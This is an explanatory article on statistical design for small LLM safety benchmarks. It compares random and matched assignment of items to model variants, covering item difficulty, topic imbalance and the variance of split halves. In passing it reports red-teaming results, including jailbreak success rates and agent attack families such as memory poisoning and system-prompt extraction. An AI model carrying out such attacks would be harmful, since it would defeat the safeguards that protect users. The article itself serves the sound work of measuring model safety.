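# Random and matched assignment of evaluation items to model variants in small safety benchmarks

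## Why evaluation items get divided between model variants

A safety benchmark for a language model is a list of test prompts or tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether a response is unsafe. A prompt or task together with its rule is called an item. Some benchmarks are short, such as *JailbreakBench* (2024), which has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. Developers often run a benchmark on two or more variants, which are versions of the same base model that differ in fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) or in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message). A judge, more often another model than a person, marks each response safe or unsafe. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), every item has its own checklist of yes-or-no questions for the judge, and a response counts as unsafe if it triggers any of them without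 an exemption. The share of responses the judge marks unsafe is the failure rate, which papers on red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) call the attack success rate.

Suppose a team has fine-tuned a model in two ways and wants to know which variant fails less often. In a crossed design, the team gives every item to both variants and compares the scores item by item. In a split design, it gives each item to only one variant, so with 100 items, variant A answers 50 and variant B answers the other 50. *From design of experiments to analysis of variance of multivariate data* (2026), a tutorial, defines two factors as crossed when every level of one occurs with every level of the other, and as nested when the levels of one do not repeat across the levels of the other. The items in a split design are therefore nested in the variants. If B fails more often in a split design,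 it may be the less safe variant, or it may have been given the harder 50 items.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) used a crossed design in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They wrote 72 system prompts (eight kinds of instruction at three levels of explicitness, with three wordings of each) and, in the full-coverage runs, paired each prompt with all 3,370 items. Because every prompt had the same items in those runs, no difference between prompts could come from a difference in items.

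Nothing about a language model normally prevents a tester from giving both variants every item. In clinical trial terms, the items are the patients and the variants are the treatments, but a prompt, unlike a patient, is unchanged by the first treatment. The model's weights also stay fixed during testing and each run starts with an empty context, so answering one item does not affect the answer to the next. Some systems do retain information between items. *Membrane* (2026), for example, describes a defence for AI agents built around a safety memory that develops as the system meets attacks. Even there, a tester can restore the same saved copy of the memory before each item and give both variants the full list.

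A split therefore needs a reason, and the usual candidates turn out to be weaker than they look.

### Reasons for a split

One reason to divide items between variants is that human red-teamers remember what worked. Someone who has just found a way to break variant A on an item will try the same attack on variant B, and B will look weaker than it would have to a fresh attacker. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) had 127 red-teamers attack three systems at OpenAI: GPT-5-Mini, a version fine-tuned to keep to higher-priority instructions when a user's message conflicts with them, and that version with an added output monitor. Each person attacked ten combinations of a system and a task type, and never met the same task type twice. The design was therefore split for each person but crossed over the whole pool, because different people attacked the same task types on different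 systems, with 17 attackers on most combinations. The researchers also worried that attackers would share what they learned, so they divided a bounty for each combination among those who succeeded, which gave attackers a reason to keep their methods to themselves. Attacks succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the fine-tuned one. Any team with several red-teamers can copy this arrangement, but a team with only one must either reuse items across variants and accept that the person learns from them, or use each item for one variant only.

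Limited human grading is another reason to divide items. A team that can pay for 100 graded responses could use 100 different items, 50 per variant, or a crossed design in which both variants answer the same 50 items. The split covers twice as many items, but the crossed design removes most of the effect of item difficulty from the comparison. There appears to be no published case of a team giving two variants separate halves because grading was scarce. Researchers tend to have a model judge every response and a person check a sample. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025), one human rater reviewed 226 of the 4,520 scored responses, spread equally over the 20 models and ten safety domains. That is about 11 responses per model, enough to help assess the judge but far too few to rank the models. Gupta and Tanwisuth used their human rater the same way, on 105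 responses.

Evaluation runs become expensive with agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a capability benchmark of long tasks, reports that one full pass costs about $285 for the cheapest model and about $30,581 for GPT-6 Astra. Each task takes an average of 94 minutes of model time. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a cost of about $46,000 for 242 agent runs. Teams usually pay more than once because, as *EarlyEval* (2026) points out, developers evaluate again after each change to the prompt, the surrounding software or the model.

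Giving each variant a different half of the tasks would halve such a bill, but so would giving both variants the same half. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, uses one smaller set of tasks for all agents, chosen to keep each agent's score close to its score on the full benchmark and to preserve the agents' ranking. Here too, there seems to be no published example of a team using separate halves to save money. The closest example is from Gupta and Tanwisuth, who used 850 requests for each of ten open-weight models but could afford only 28 to 30 for each of three frontier models in the same refusal analysis. They warn that the different item sets limit direct comparison between models. When they repeated the analysis with all 13 models on the same 28 requests, the estimates of how well each model told unsafe requests from safe ones shifted.

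Training can also spoil items, because a variant's safe response to an item it was trained on may show only that it has seen the item before. *HarmBench* (2024), a larger collection of harmful requests, sets aside 100 for development and 410 for testing, and bars developers from building attacks or defences with the test portion. *Membrane* lets its defence learn from 80 of 400 HarmBench requests and tests it on the other 320, and it splits 208 agent tasks from a second benchmark into 32 for learning and 176 for testing. Both arrangements leave untouched items, and every variant can be tested on all of them. Every variant can also be tested on all the items that developers never see. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced in July 2026 to test models on datasets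 closed to their developers.

Training forces a split in one situation, when a team has tuned variant A on one half of the items and variant B on the other. Each variant can then be tested fairly only on the half it was not tuned on, so no item is fair to both. This could happen in a small project that used its whole benchmark for tuning, but there appears to be no published safety comparison of this kind.

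The last reason is that dividing items between variants gets confused with dividing them between stages of the work, which teams often do by keeping one set for tuning and another for the final test. In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) optimised safety instructions for a small Google model. They expanded JailbreakBench to 300 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and split them into three sets of 100 pairs, one for the optimisation, one for picking promising candidates and one for the final test. Every candidate that reached the final test faced the same 100 pairs, so the candidates were crossed with the items. Under the original, unoptimised instruction, the model's failure rate was 15.58% on the selection set and 13.81% on the test set, even though the researchers had balanced the sets for topic and difficulty. A team that scored one instruction on the selection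 set and its rival on the test set could therefore find a gap of 1.8 points between two identical instructions.

### What makes two failure rates comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out when a difference between two failure rates supports a conclusion about safety. Its argument starts from the point that observed rates are estimates, and that evaluators want to compare the quantities being estimated. In a red-teaming test, that quantity is a probability of attack success. It has a definite meaning only after the team has specified what counts as an unsafe response, which distribution of harmful requests it cares about, under what conditions the attacks take place, and how it combines several attempts at one request into a single verdict.

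From this they derive two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the underlying quantities. Their analogy is a drug trial that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under the new one, which would be invalid at any sample size. They find the same mistake in a well-known jailbreaking study, which reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for an older one. The new method had 392 responses per request and needed only one to succeed, while the older method had a single response. A request that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

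Their other condition is measurement validity, meaning that the observed rates must be sound measurements of those quantities. The prompts have to be harmful in the intended sense, and the judge has to make the same kinds of error on both systems. In their example, two systems each have a true failure rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But the judge misses more unsafe responses from one system and raises more false alarms on the other, so the expected measured rates are 46% and 60%. This matters for variants because fine-tuning can change the style and length of responses as well as their safety. Giving both variants the same items does not correct for differences in the judge's errors.

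Kaur (2026) similarly argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate depends on the model and on the attack method, scoring rule, threat model and sampling protocol. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

If the team divides the items at random, both halves are samples from the same list, so each variant's failure rate estimates its rate over that list and the two can be compared. If the team instead gives variant A the cybercrime items and variant B the self-harm items, the rates are not comparable, and a larger benchmark would not help. A pilot evaluation by NIST (2025) is an extreme example. Three applications received risk scores of 2.88, 4.29 and 6.30 out of 10, but the first had planned travel, the second had discussed television series without spoilers and the third had planned meals. NIST warned that comparisons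 between them are not meaningful.

Quantities can be comparable even when their estimates are poor. Chouldechova and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with problems of validity, meaning bias and systematic mismeasurement, and only secondarily with sampling variation. For a random split, sampling variation is the main concern, because the design is coherent but how much noise the random assignment adds is still an open question.

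A team must also decide how broadly its claim applies. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", its performance across all similar questions. The same distinction applies to failure rates. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that work, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the broader claim must allow for the possibility that the benchmark could have contained different questions.

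When both variants answer all 100 items, a claim about those 100 items has no sampling error from the choice of items. When the items are split between the variants, neither answers the whole list, so even this claim depends on which items each variant received. Under both designs, a claim that extends beyond the 100 items carries the uncertainty of having only 100 items. Kaur adds that predicting behaviour in use from test results requires a large enough sample, test inputs that resemble the real ones, and good behaviour that extends beyond the particular prompts in the test. The method of assigning items cannot ensure either of the last two conditions.

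### A running example

The calculations from here on use an invented case in which a team has 100 items and two variants. Each item has a true failure rate for each variant, which is the share of responses that would be unsafe if the team sampled that variant on that item many times. The mean rate is 15% for both variants, so neither is safer overall. The standard deviation across items is 0.30 for each variant. The correlation between the two variants' rates, called the item correlation *r*, is 0.9, so items that draw more unsafe responses from one variant (harder items) mostly do so from the other. The team collects one response per item from each variant that receives the item.

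The list has 100 items, as JailbreakBench does, and the mean failure rate of 15% is close to the baseline of Dherin and colleagues. The standard deviation of 0.30 and the 0.9 are assumptions. A standard deviation of 0.30 is large for a mean of 15%, since the maximum is about 0.36, which occurs when the variant always fails on 15 items and never fails on the other 85. A list would have exactly the assumed mean and standard deviation if, for example, the variant never failed on 80 items and failed three times in four on the other 20.

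A single response is either unsafe (1) or safe (0). For an item with true failure rate *p*, the variance of that response is *p*(1 − *p*). The average over all items equals the mean of *p* minus the mean of *p*², and the mean of *p*² is the squared mean plus the variance across items, 0.15² + 0.30² = 0.1125. The average response variance per item is therefore

0.15 − 0.1125 = 0.15 × 0.85 − 0.09 = 0.0375.

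The total variance of one response to an item picked at random is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. Response noise, the variation that remains when the same variant answers the same item again, accounts for 0.0375 of this. The other 0.09, about 71%, comes from differences between items, which a random split can divide unevenly between the variants. For simplicity, suppose the 20 hard items in the list are the same for both variants. If a random split sends 12 of them to A and 8 to B, the expected failure rates are 18% and 12%, although the two variants are equally safe.

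## How uneven safety items are in difficulty and topic

In the running example, nearly all of a variant's failures occur on a minority of items. Most published item-level results show a similar pattern, but how uneven a list is depends on the models, the sampling settings and how the items were chosen.

### Difficulty and discrimination

Much of the evidence comes from item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is from the same table of right and wrong answers. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied it to six safety benchmarks, with language models as the test-takers and safe responses as the right answers. They used the two-parameter logistic model, in which the probability that model *m* responds safely to item *j* is

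P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp[−*a*ⱼ(*θ*ₘ − *b*ⱼ)]).

Here *θ*ₘ is the safety ability of model *m*. The difficulty *b*ⱼ of item *j* is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of responding safely, and the discrimination *a*ⱼ sets how steeply that chance rises around *b*ⱼ. Difficulty is therefore measured on the ability scale, not as a failure rate, although items with a high *b* are mostly the ones that many models fail.

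An easy item with *b* = −2 and *a* = 1 barely separates a model of ability 0, which fails it 12% of the time, from a model of ability 2, which fails it 2% of the time. A hard item with *b* = 1 and *a* = 2 separates the same models sharply, with failure rates of 88% and 12%. This separation depends on the hard item's discrimination (*a*) as well as its difficulty (*b*). If its discrimination were 0.5, the failure rates would be 62% and 38%.

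Spagliardi and colleagues summarise the spread of discrimination in each benchmark by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Benchmark | Models | Items | Coefficient of variation of discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 0.46 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 0.61 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 0.69 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 0.92 |
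| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | 0.93 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 0.97 |

In the benchmarks at the bottom of the table, a few items provide most of the information that distinguishes models. The 100-item benchmark is the most uniform of the six, which is mildly reassuring for small lists, though it is only one case. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of 192 models and eight benchmarks with 5,255 items, found that item discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark.

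Many models also score close to 100%. On HarmBench, 19 of the 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of the items, and on Anthropic Red Team, 67 did. The fitted model still spreads those 67 over abilities from 1.19 to 6.06. But on 1,000 items, a score of 95.7% means 43 unsafe responses and a score of 99.9% means one, so the ranking of the safest models depends on very few items. When a team compares two reasonably safe variants on a small benchmark, usually most items draw a safe response from both variants and a handful produce nearly all the failures.

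### How often one model fails each item

A panel study that collects one response per model and item cannot show how often a model fails a given item. Chouldechova and colleagues measured this for Llama 2 13B Chat, an older open-weight model. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under about 50 sampling settings, then plotted histograms of the per-request failure rates.

The mean failure rate stayed near 20% under almost every setting, but the shape of the histogram changed with temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. With no randomness, a model gives the same response every time, so each request's failure rate is 0 or 1. As the temperature rose, the rates spread out between 0 and 1. Many requests failed less often, and others that had effectively never failed began to fail occasionally.

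The shape of the histogram affects how variance splits between item differences and response noise. With a mean of 20%, the total variance of a single response is always 0.16. If every item's rate is 0 or 1, all of that variance lies between items. As the rates move away from 0 and 1, more of it becomes response noise. In the running example, 71% of the variance lies between items, which is closer to the deterministic extreme. A team that samples its variants at a high temperature should expect a smaller share, and should not use a figure measured at a different temperature.

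### Differences between topics

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports failure rates by topic for a benchmark of about the right size. It tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 hazard categories. The models received each request first in plain form and then wrapped in various jailbreak attacks.

| Hazard category | Failure rate, plain requests | Failure rate, under attack |
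|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% |

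On plain requests, the highest rate of unsafe responses (39 of 192) is thirteen times the lowest (3 of 192). Each rate comes from giving 24 requests to each of eight models.

Even so, hazard category accounts for only about 4% of the variance in responses. The 11 plain-request rates have a variance of about 0.0036, compared with 0.0985 for a single response at an overall failure rate of 11.08%. The rest of the variance comes from differences between items in the same category, differences between models, and response noise. Balancing the halves of this list by hazard would remove only a small part of the imbalance in difficulty.

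Maple and colleagues probably narrowed the differences in difficulty through how they chose their requests. They tested about 12,000 candidates on 12 models, kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two, and then favoured the ones that most models handled safely, so very easy and very hard requests were both unlikely to be selected.

Topic can matter much more. *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 600 tasks for tool-using agents, 100 in each of six attack families. Without any added defence, the models failed 54.4% of the tasks in two families: memory poisoning, which plants harmful content in an agent's stored memory, and memory extraction, which tries to extract protected information. In the other four families, failure rates were between 9.0% and 20.8%. By the same calculation as before, attack family accounts for about 18% of the variance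 of a single response. The family labels are still coarse. Of the 100 memory-extraction tasks, 30 ask for exact secrets or system prompts, and 49 ask about the agent's policies or architecture.

Chouldechova and colleagues warn against reading such gaps as evidence that a model is weaker on one topic than on another. Benchmark authors rarely calibrate difficulty across risk areas, and may in effect test adult content at a novice level and hate at a graduate level. For dividing items between variants, it doesn't matter whether a category is hard because of the models or because of how the requests are written.

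### Near-duplicates and shared templates

A set of 100 items may hold much less information than 100 distinct items would. *AdvBench*, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is an extreme case. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that over 45% of its requests are near-identical at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found clusters of similar prompts in every benchmark it examined. It suggests that adversarial sets have them because benchmark authors often build the prompts in a category iteratively around one vulnerability.

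Kaur gives the standard correction, which survey statisticians call the design effect. For groups of *m* items whose results have a correlation of *ρ* within a group, it is

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

and the effective number of items is the count divided by this figure. Suppose a team writes 20 templates and makes five items from each. If *ρ* is 0.5, the design effect is 3 and the 100 items are worth about 33 independent ones. If *ρ* is 0.1, they are worth about 71.

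The value of *ρ* is easy to get wrong because similarly worded items may not produce similar results. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, has a set of 200 queries, 38 of them redundant. It counts 162 effective queries and concludes that an interval treating all 200 as independent is too narrow by a factor of √(200/162) = 1.11. All the redundant queries come from one source, whose 66 queries form 28 groups, the largest with 12 members.

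In the average, a group of 12 items has 12 times the weight of a single item. Counting each group once would be correct if all groups had equal weight. For groups of unequal size, *m* in the formula is the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the number of items, here 486/200 = 2.43. If near-copies always gave the same result, the effective number of items would be about 82 and the interval would be too narrow by a factor of 1.56. The figure of 162 is right only if the correlation within groups is about 0.16.

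Repeated responses to one item are clustered in the same way. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and found a problem with four prompts, one of which disrupted the model in about half of its responses. Those 1,640 responses provide far less information about harmful requests in general than single responses to 1,640 separate prompts would.

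If a team randomly assigns each item separately, near-duplicates do not make the two halves of a list more uneven in difficulty, because the expected imbalance depends only on how widely difficulty varies over the list. Randomly assigning whole template families together increases the expected imbalance. For claims about harmful requests beyond the list, precision depends on the effective number of items, which near-duplicates reduce whether assignment is random or matched.

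### Sources of a difficulty score

To match items before assignment, or adjust for their difficulty afterwards, a team needs a difficulty score obtained before the comparison. Some item lists include a rough score, such as the difficulty tiers in Dherin and colleagues' expanded JailbreakBench. A score's usefulness depends on *R*², the share it explains of the variance in item difficulty, where each item's difficulty is summed over both variants.

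The most obvious source is the base model from which the team made both variants. The team samples *k* responses to each item and takes the share that are unsafe. The reliability of this score, meaning the squared correlation between the measured rates and the base model's true rates, is

variance across items / (variance across items + response noise / *k*).

If the base model resembles the variants in the running example, the two variances are 0.09 and 0.0375. Reliability is then 0.71 with one response per item, 0.92 with five and 0.96 with ten. Even if the base model's rates were measured perfectly, they might differ from the variants' rates. If the correlation between its true rates and the variants' summed rates were 0.8, *R*² could not exceed 0.64. It would be about 0.45 with one response per item and 0.59 with five, so sampling more than a few responses per item would add little.

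These figures assume that difficulty varies widely between items. If a model rarely fails on any item, a single response is nearly useless as a score. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 7B 50 unaltered AdvBench requests. With one response per request, their judge found no failures, so all 50 requests would have scored the same. With 100 responses per request, it found at least one failure for half of the requests. Some of these failures may be false alarms, since the judge had 100 chances per request to make a mistake.

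Extra responses also don't correct for a judge that repeats the same error on the same item. On a calibration set of mostly attacked requests, the judge that Maple and colleagues used passed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The 37.9% rate cannot hold for the plain requests, where the judge flagged only 11% of all responses. If such errors depend on the topic or the format of the answer, an item's difficulty score partly reflects the judge's errors.

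A team can instead average over a panel of other models. This reduces the influence of any one model's quirks, but a small panel gives a coarse score. With 12 models and one response from each, the estimated failure rate for an item that 20% of similar models would fail has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The panel also has to resemble the variants. Spagliardi and colleagues caution that their item parameters describe the particular models they tested and are not intrinsic properties of the items. A score from a panel of weak models may be a poor predictor of which items a strong model will fail.

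Fitted item parameters refine the panel average, but their reliability depends heavily on how the analyst fits them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fitted each half separately. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the other. With a plain fit, the items kept 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding priors, which pull extreme estimates towards typical values, raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

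Those results are for discrimination, which is usually harder to estimate than difficulty. For matching, a fitted difficulty probably adds little to a plain average of the panel's scores when every model has answered every item. It is mainly useful for putting models that answered different items on a common scale, which helps when analysing a split, especially one with a few anchor items that both variants answer.

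Assuming that every item measures the same ability is also risky. In the same study, a single factor explained 47% of the variance between models across the eight benchmarks, and three factors explained 77%. Models that did well on one benchmark of harmful requests tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are truthful. No single order of difficulty fits every model when a list mixes such items.

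An author's difficulty label takes almost no effort to produce and deserves the least trust until someone has checked it against responses. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published list of 160 requests that were all supposed to break a provider's usage policy. Ten were filed under political activities. They judged that complying with one of these would clearly violate the policy, that seven were borderline and that two were harmless. Across the whole list, models failed on 31% to 52% of requests, but failure rates reached 80% to 94% in some categories. Some of the apparently hard items were probably requests that a model could reasonably answer. These labels describe harm rather than difficulty, but an author who misjudges whether a request is harmful is unlikely to predict well how often models will fail on it.

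The last source is the text of the item. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) compared the difficulty of prompts that lie close together in an embedding, a numerical representation of their meaning. Neighbouring prompts had positively correlated difficulties in 89% of 631 configurations on four benchmarks. But the correlations were weak, averaging between 0.10 and 0.21 at one similarity threshold, compared with zero for random pairs. One neighbour's difficulty would therefore explain only 1% to 4% of the variance in an item's own difficulty, and the average of a large group of mutually similar items only about 10% to 21%. Text similarity is a good way to find duplicates, but it predicts difficulty too poorly to replace running a model.

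### When fine-tuning changes which items are hard

A base model's score is useful only if fine-tuning mostly preserves the order of item difficulty. There is good evidence that fine-tuning changes safety overall. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared training a model on new content with training it on its own answers to the same questions. New content reduced safety far more than the model's own answers, which left it only slightly worse in the end. If new content is the cause, two variants trained on different material could well become weaker on different items.

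The size and even the direction of the change vary. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that safety generally fell during the first two passes through the training data and then improved. By the end, two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start, and one smaller model was safer. A difficulty score that fits a variant's final version may therefore fit an earlier checkpoint poorly. The effect of system prompts varies too. In SafeClawBench, a short defensive instruction cut Kimi K2.5's failure rate from 44.2% to 21.7%, while Claude Opus 4.7's rose from 9.0% to 10.3%.

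There is less direct evidence that one topic shifts more than others. *DataShield* (2026) compares harmful responses by topic before and after fine-tuning on data with no explicitly malicious content, and finds them in several sensitive categories afterwards. This shows that the damage can reach topics absent from the training data, but not how much it differs between topics.

When Maple and colleagues wrapped the same requests in attacks, the failure rate for violent crimes rose by 15 points, while the rate for sexual content fell by almost 3. In their table, the rank correlation between hazards' failure rates with and without attacks is only about 0.5. They suggest that models have the most refusal behaviour to lose on the hazards they refuse most often. Fine-tuning that weakens refusals in general could work the same way, and the items that looked easiest for the base model would then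 shift the most.

To see how this affects a split, suppose ten of the 100 items in the running example concern self-harm, and the base model fails each of them 5% of the time. Variant A behaves exactly like the base model, and so does variant B, except that fine-tuning raised its failure rate on the self-harm items to 60%. Over the whole list, B's failure rate is 5.5 percentage points higher than A's.

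The base model's score rates all ten self-harm items as easy, so halves that are perfectly balanced on that score can still contain different numbers of them. If B receives seven, its expected failure rate is 7.7 points higher than A's, and if it receives three, the gap is 3.3 points. About one in three random splits is at least that uneven, and balancing on the base score does little to prevent this because the score doesn't distinguish self-harm items from other easy items. The score would still look excellent by the usual measure, with an *R*² of about 0.93, because most of the variation in difficulty comes from other sources. A team that expects fine-tuning to affect a particular topic should therefore count that topic's items in each half, even if its difficulty score performs well overall.

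## How far apart two random halves are likely to be

In an example with four items and two identical variants, each item has the same true failure rate for both variants. The four rates are 0%, 10%, 30% and 80%. A team picks two items at random for variant A and gives the other two to variant B. There are six ways to do this, which form three pairs that differ only in which variant gets which half.

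| One variant's items | The other variant's items | Expected failure rates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 10% | 30%, 80% | 5% and 55% | 50 points |
| 0%, 30% | 10%, 80% | 15% and 45% | 30 points |
| 0%, 80% | 10%, 30% | 40% and 20% | 20 points |

No split of this list gives the two variants equally difficult items. Suppose A gets the two easiest items and the team samples ten responses to each item. If the counts match the true rates, A gives 1 unsafe response out of 20 and B gives 11 out of 20. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions, returns a p-value of about 0.001 if the team treats the 40 responses as independent. The test fails here because the team randomised four items rather than 40 responses, and a third of all possible splits would give two identical variants a gap this large.

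A gets the harder half as often as B does, so A's failure rate minus B's averages zero over the six splits. The variance of that difference is (0.50² + 0.30² + 0.20²)/3 = 0.127, so its standard deviation is 36 percentage points.

### The gap at different benchmark sizes

Longer lists have too many splits to write out, but a short formula gives the variance. Let *N* be the number of items and *S* the standard deviation of their true failure rates for one fixed model. When a team draws *n* items at random without replacement, the variance of the mean failure rate of those items is (1 − *n*/*N*)*S*²/*n*. For half the list, *n* = *N*/2, so the variance is *S*²/*N*.

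The other half contains everything left over. If the first half's mean is 3 points above the mean of the whole list, the second half's must be 3 points below it, and the gap between them is 6 points. The gap is always twice the first half's deviation, so its variance is four times as large:

Var(gap) = 4*S*²/*N*, with a standard deviation of 2*S*/√*N*.

Here *S*² is the sum of squared deviations divided by *N* − 1. For the four-item list, *S*² is 0.38/3 = 0.127. Since 4/*N* is 1, the formula also gives 0.127, which matches the full enumeration. With 100 items, dividing by *N* instead would change *S* by only half a percent, so the calculations below ignore the difference.

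With the running example's standard deviation of 0.30, random halves differ in difficulty as follows.

| Items in the whole list | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance of a gap of 5 points or more | Chance of a gap of 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.5 points | 56% | 24% |
| 100 | 6.0 points | 40% | 10% |
| 200 | 4.2 points | 24% | 2% |
| 400 | 3.0 points | 10% | 0.1% |

These gaps are differences in true failure rate, before any response noise. Halving the typical gap takes four times as many items, so a random split that is tolerable on a benchmark of several hundred items can be a poor choice on one of 50.

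The percentages assume that the gap follows a normal distribution. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the conditions under which this holds for large lists, mainly that no single item accounts for much of the total variation. The approximation is rougher on a small safety benchmark. If the running example's list consists of 20 items that fail three times in four and 80 that never fail, the gap can only be a multiple of 3 points. By exact count, 45% of splits divide the hard items 12 to 8 or more unevenly, giving a gap of at least 6 points.

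The results also depend on *S*, which a team has to estimate for its own list and models. For a mean failure rate of 15%, *S* cannot be much above 0.36, so the standard deviation of the gap on 100 items is at most about 7.1 points. If *S* were 0.10, the standard deviation would be 2 points. Dherin and colleagues found a 1.8-point difference between two balanced sets of 100 requests. This is small, since the gap between two random sets of that size would have a standard deviation of 4.2 points if *S* were 0.30.

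Very safe models have smaller gaps in percentage points but larger ones relative to their failure rates. Suppose a model always fails on two of the 100 items and never on the rest. The standard deviation of the gap is 2.8 points, but the chance that both bad items land in the same half is 49/99. When that happens, one of two identical variants has a failure rate of 4% and the other has a rate of zero.

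### How topics divide

Topic counts follow the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement and is also the basis of Fisher's exact test. If ten of the 100 items concern self-harm, the probability that exactly *k* of them go to variant A is

P(*k*) = C(10, *k*) × C(90, 50 − *k*) / C(100, 50),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The two variants are interchangeable for this purpose, so the table adds each division to its mirror image.

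| Division of a ten-item topic | Share of random splits |
|---|---|
| 5 to 5 | 26% |
| 6 to 4 | 42% |
| 7 to 3 | 23% |
| 8 to 2 | 7.6% |
| 9 to 1 or 10 to 0 | 1.6% |

A division of 7 to 3 or worse therefore happens in about 32% of splits, and 8 to 2 or worse in about 9%. Larger topics divide more evenly in proportion. Maple and colleagues have 24 plain requests per hazard in a list of 264, and a random split would divide a given hazard 17 to 7 or worse only about 5% of the time.

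A benchmark usually has several topics, and any of them can divide unevenly. With ten topics of ten items each, a random split leaves an average of 3.2 topics divided 7 to 3 or worse. The chance that at least one topic is that uneven is about 97%, and the chance that at least one is divided 8 to 2 or worse is about 60%. Treating the topics as independent would give 62% for the second figure, which is slightly too high because each variant receives exactly 50 items, so a surplus in one topic forces a shortage elsewhere. A team that checks its topic counts after a random split will almost always find a topic that looks unevenly divided, even though the randomisation worked as it should.

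How much an uneven topic matters depends on how its failure rate compares with the others. On Maple and colleagues' plain requests, the models failed 20.31% of the time on sexual content and 1.56% on violent crimes. Imagine a 100-item list with ten requests of each kind. Variant B gets eight of the sexual content requests and two of the violent crime ones, and variant A gets the reverse. This is a very unlucky draw on the two most different hazards, and it raises B's expected failure rate relative to A's by

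6 × (0.2031 − 0.0156) / 50 = 2.25 points.

That is well below the 6-point standard deviation that item difficulty as a whole produces in the running example. If the two hazards were replaced with attack families that differ as much as those in SafeClawBench, where failure rates ranged from 9.0% to 54.4%, the same draw would add 5.4 points. An uneven split of topics is also a serious problem when fine-tuning has made one variant much worse on a single topic, as in the earlier self-harm example.

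### Two variants that find different items hard

So far we have assumed that both variants have the same true rate on each item, but real variants differ. The statistician Jerzy Neyman derived the general result in 1923, giving the variance of a difference in means under random assignment. In his framework, every item has two fixed rates, *p*ᵢA for variant A and *p*ᵢB for variant B, and the experiment can measure only one of them. Only the assignment of items to variants is random.

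*A First Course in Causal Inference* proves the theorem for groups of any size. If A gets *n*A items and B gets *n*B, the variance of the difference between their mean rates is

*n*B/(*n*A*N*) × *S*A² + *n*A/(*n*B*N*) × *S*B² + (2/*N*) × *S*AB,

where *S*A² and *S*B² are the variances of the two sets of rates across the whole list and *S*AB is their covariance. With equal halves, the first two fractions both become 1/*N* and the expression simplifies to

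(*S*A² + *S*B² + 2*S*AB)/*N* = Var(*s*)/*N*,

where *s*ᵢ = *p*ᵢA + *p*ᵢB is the item's failure rate summed over both variants.

The error in the difference A − B depends on the sum *p*ᵢA + *p*ᵢB because moving an item from B's half to A's changes both totals. A's total of expected failures rises by *p*ᵢA, and B's falls by *p*ᵢB. Both changes increase A − B, so the item's effect on the comparison is proportional to the sum. Items that both variants fail often therefore affect the comparison most. If the variants are identical, *s*ᵢ is 2*p*ᵢ, and the formula reduces to the earlier 4*S*²/*N*.

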